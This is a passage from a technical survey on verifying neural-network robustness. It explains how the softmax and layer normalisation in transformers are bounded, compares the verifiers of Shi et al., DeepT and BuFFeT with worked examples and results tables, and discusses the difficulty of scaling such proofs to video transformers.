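The bound is much looser for a whole Mamba block, which contains many such state values and several other layers. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of stock-market data. At 5,000 steps, a bound based on earlier work was about 540 times as large as their bound for one model and about 20,000 times as large for the other. But their bounds were still between 306,000 and 3.2 million times as large as the changes that gradient attacks found.

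Most of this gap arises because the bound has to hold for every input. When Humphries and Midgley instead followed small perturbations around one known input, the bound was at most 12.7 times the change the attacks found. This local calculation has to be repeated for each new sequence.

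## Self-attention in sequence and video models

A recurrent network passes information along a sequence through its state. In a self-attention layer, the output at each position depends directly on every other position, so a change to one word or frame can affect the whole sequence within a single layer. Transformers are networks built from such layers. Researchers have published sound relaxations for softmax and layer normalisation since 2020, but the resulting proofs cover only small input changes and small networks. Varghese and colleagues call the verification of large video transformers an open problem, but they are wrong that "sound relaxations for softmax / layer normalisation are still missing".

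### What an attention layer computes

For each position i, the layer multiplies the input by three matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/(exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)) and outputᵢ = pᵢ₁v₁ + … + pᵢₙvₙ,

where d is the length of a query and n is the number of positions. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores s into positive weights p that add up to 1. The scores and the output both contain products of two quantities that depend on the input, like the gates of an LSTM. A transformer also uses layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values at each position so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.

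The softmax is easy to bound badly. Suppose there are two scores, a and b, each anywhere in [0, 1]. The first weight is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Its numerator lies in [1, 2.718] and its denominator in [2, 5.437], so dividing the separate ranges gives 0.184 to 1.359. But a weight can't exceed 1. The error arises because eᵃ appears in both ranges, once at its largest and once at its smallest. Dividing the top and bottom by eᵃ removes the repetition:

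p₁ = 1/(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ).

Since b − a lies in [−1, 1], the exact range is 0.269 to 0.731. The same rearrangement gives the exact range of each weight for any number of scores if the scores vary independently, so even IBP can bound a single softmax weight well.

Using a separate range for each attention weight still ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. If the two values are fixed at 10 and 11, the output is 10p₁ + 11p₂ = 10 + p₂, which lies between 10.27 and 10.73. With separate ranges for p₁ and p₂, the verifier computes an output range of 5.65 to 15.35.

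### Linear bounds for every operation

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) split the softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bound each nonlinear step above and below with linear functions. For the products, they use one lower and one upper McCormick plane, always chosen by the same rule. For the exponential, the upper bound is the line through the curve's endpoints, and the lower bound is a tangent.

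The sum of the exponentials is a denominator, so the tangent must be chosen to keep the sum's lower bound positive. Shi and colleagues place the tangent point at the middle of the interval. If the interval is wide, they move the point to just under 1 above the lower end, which keeps the line slightly positive there.

We applied these formulas step by step to the two-score example, for three ranges of the scores.

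| Both scores in | Exact range of p₁ | Separate intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.452 to 0.553 | 0.474 to 0.530 |
| [0, 1] | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.184 to 1.359 | 0.221 to 1.497 |
| [0, 3] | 0.047 to 0.953 | 0.025 to 10.0 | 0.001 to 373 |

The linear bounds are nearly exact when the scores barely change, but useless when the scores change a lot. For scores in [0, 3], the true denominator is at least 2, while its lower linear bound falls to 0.054. A program can cap the range at 1, but the linear expression it passes to the next step remains loose.

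This matters most in deep networks, where loose bounds after one layer widen the range of the scores in the next. Shi and colleagues tested networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, with up to three layers, four attention heads and a hidden size of 256. An attacker may move the vector that represents one word by a limited Euclidean distance. The table gives the results for the most sensitive word in each sentence, averaged over ten sentences from Yelp reviews.

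| Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.384 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.00000014 | 0.116 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.00000000043 | 0.042 | 0.826 |

With one layer, the certified distance is 55% of the distance to the nearest harmful word, and with three layers it is 5%. Some of the gap between the two distances may reflect a real weakness in the network, because a point between two words could also change the answer. On shorter film-review sentences from the SST dataset, the percentage falls more slowly, from 75% to 34%.

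On Yelp, each extra layer divides the certified distance by about three. If this continued, a 12-layer network would have a certified distance of about 0.000002. Shi and colleagues avoided large pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered such models too hard to verify tightly.

Shi and colleagues also reduce the computation. Back-substitution through attention has to track every pair of positions, so they instead carry the bounds forward through the attention layers, as linear functions of only the words that may change, and use back-substitution for the other layers. On smaller networks trained on Yelp, this combination certified a distance of 0.866 in 26 seconds, while full back-substitution certified 0.867 in 140 seconds. Carrying the bounds forward through every layer took 12 seconds but certified only 0.576.

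### Layer normalisation

Subtracting the mean is linear, so a verifier can treat it exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation is much harder. Suppose four values are 1 + t, −1 − t, 1 − t and t − 1, with t between −1.2 and 1.2. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is √(1 + t²), which is at least 1. But each value is zero for some t, so a verifier that bounds each square separately gets a lower bound of 0 for all four. The lower bound on the denominator then comes only from the small constant added to prevent division by zero. If this constant is 0.00001 under the square root, the bound on a normalised value is nearly 700, although the true maximum is 1.41.

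Shi and colleagues provide sound linear bounds for the square, the square root and the reciprocal, so their method covers standard layer normalisation. In their main experiments, however, they removed the division by the standard deviation. For a one-layer Yelp network, this raised the certified distance from 0.008 to 0.384 and lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.5%.

These two distances are not directly comparable, because the nearest harmful word was at 15.1 in the standard network and at 0.695 in the modified one. Standard normalisation makes the scale of the word vectors almost irrelevant, so training may have left them much larger in that network. The certificate covers 0.055% of the distance to the nearest harmful word in the standard network and 55% in the modified one, which is an even greater difference than between the two certified distances.

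A verifier could also cap its bounds on layer normalisation, because none of n numbers can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean. Before the layer applies its learned scale and shift, a normalised value therefore never exceeds 1.73 in the example, or about 16 with 256 values. This bound is sound but too loose to prove much when the changes are small.

### Keeping more of the dependence

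*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes instead of separate linear bounds. The noise symbols of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, but DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes can also limit the combined length of a group of symbols. For example, 100 symbols with coefficients of 0.1 can move a neuron by up to 10 if they vary independently, but by at most 1 if their combined Euclidean length is at most 1.

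Zonotopes suit attention because the query and key at one position come from the same input. Suppose a query entry is 1 + e and a key entry is 1 − e, with e in [−1, 1]. Their product is 1 − e², which never exceeds 1. A zonotope can cancel the two linear terms and bound the rest exactly. Using only the range of each entry, [0, 2], gives an upper bound of 4. Even the best combination of the McCormick planes gives 2.

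According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), DeepT uses the fact that the softmax weights add up to 1, and it merges noise symbols to save time. DeepT's developers report certified distances on average 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. They also certified sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improves the softmax step alone. The approach is to find a convex function below the softmax weight and a concave one above it. Any tangent plane to one of these functions is then a valid linear bound. In the two-score example, let t = b − a. The line 1.543 + 1.175t lies above eᵗ on [−1, 1], so

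p₁ ≥ 1/(2.543 + 1.175t).

The right-hand side is convex, and its tangent at t = 1 gives an exact lower bound of 0.269, compared with 0.221 from the step-by-step linear bounds. In tests on 500 MNIST images with three self-attention networks, the new bounds certified substantially more images than the earlier linear ones. Layer normalisation and the products in attention still need separate bounds.

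### Transformer verification in 2026

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the planes for the products. Their tool, BuFFeT, starts from both upper McCormick planes, U₁ and U₂. The smaller of the two at each point is a tighter bound than either plane, but it has a crease. BuFFeT writes it as

U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

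and replaces the ReLU with a line of slope α between 0 and 1. The result is (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a mixture of the two planes like those in Prover. Shi and colleagues' fixed choice corresponds to α = 0.

The slower version of BuFFeT tunes every α by gradient descent, as Prover does with its mixture weights. The faster version chooses between the two planes by comparing the largest positive and negative values of U₁ − U₂. These two values have equal magnitude whenever the query and key entries vary over separate ranges. For the earlier gate in [0.2, 0.8] and value in [−1, 1], the difference runs from −1.2 to 1.2. The published rule therefore always produces a tie, so any gain must come from how the program breaks ties or from computing the ranges differently.

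Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers on 140 tasks each, allowing one word to change. The slower version of BuFFeT certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' 2020 method did on six-layer networks with a hidden size of 512. On TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers, the distances were at most about 2.7 times as large. The two methods differed little on one-layer networks. Liu and colleagues treat the 2020 method as the state of the art and do not compare BuFFeT with DeepT, so these gains do not show which of the two newer tools is better. Their standard networks still omit the division by the standard deviation.

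General verification tools vary in their support for attention. Tumlin and colleagues write that *NNV3* does not yet handle it, although work on star sets for transformers has begun. GenBaB could in principle split the nonlinear operations in attention. Varghese and colleagues write that H²V scales to vision transformers for geometric changes. Randomised smoothing works for any architecture, but neither it nor H²V gives a deterministic proof.

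### What changes with video

The proofs above are for short texts and small images. A video transformer that cuts a 16-frame clip of 224 × 224 pixels into blocks of two frames by 16 × 16 pixels has 1,568 positions and about 2.5 million scores per attention head, compared with 1,024 for a 32-word sentence.

Shi and colleagues' forward calculation saves work when only a few positions can change, but an ℓ∞ ball over the clip lets all of them change. After the first layer, each attention score can depend on all 2.4 million input values. Storing a lower and an upper linear bound for every score would take about 47 terabytes per head. If the only allowed change is to brighten or darken the whole clip by one shared amount, each bound needs a single coefficient, and all the bounds fit into about 20 megabytes. A perturbation set this narrow would solve the memory problem, but the bounds could still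 be too loose after several layers.

STBP's exact first layer could also work here. Cutting the clip into blocks and multiplying each by a matrix is linear, so Theorem 1 gives the exact range of every resulting value under shared perturbations. IBP could then bound the remaining layers, using the rearranged softmax formula. The Lipschitz continuation, which gave STBP its best certified results, is harder to transfer because a product has no fixed stretching factor. Increasing x by 0.1 changes x² by 0.21 at x = 1 but by 2.01 at x = 10, so the factor would have to depend on the range of the inputs.

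Dropped or repeated frames are a separate problem. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that Shi and colleagues' method and DeepT mainly cover word substitutions, not insertions, deletions or swaps. Like a deleted word, a missing frame shifts the position of everything after it, so a ball around the original clip usually contains the altered clip only if ε is very large.
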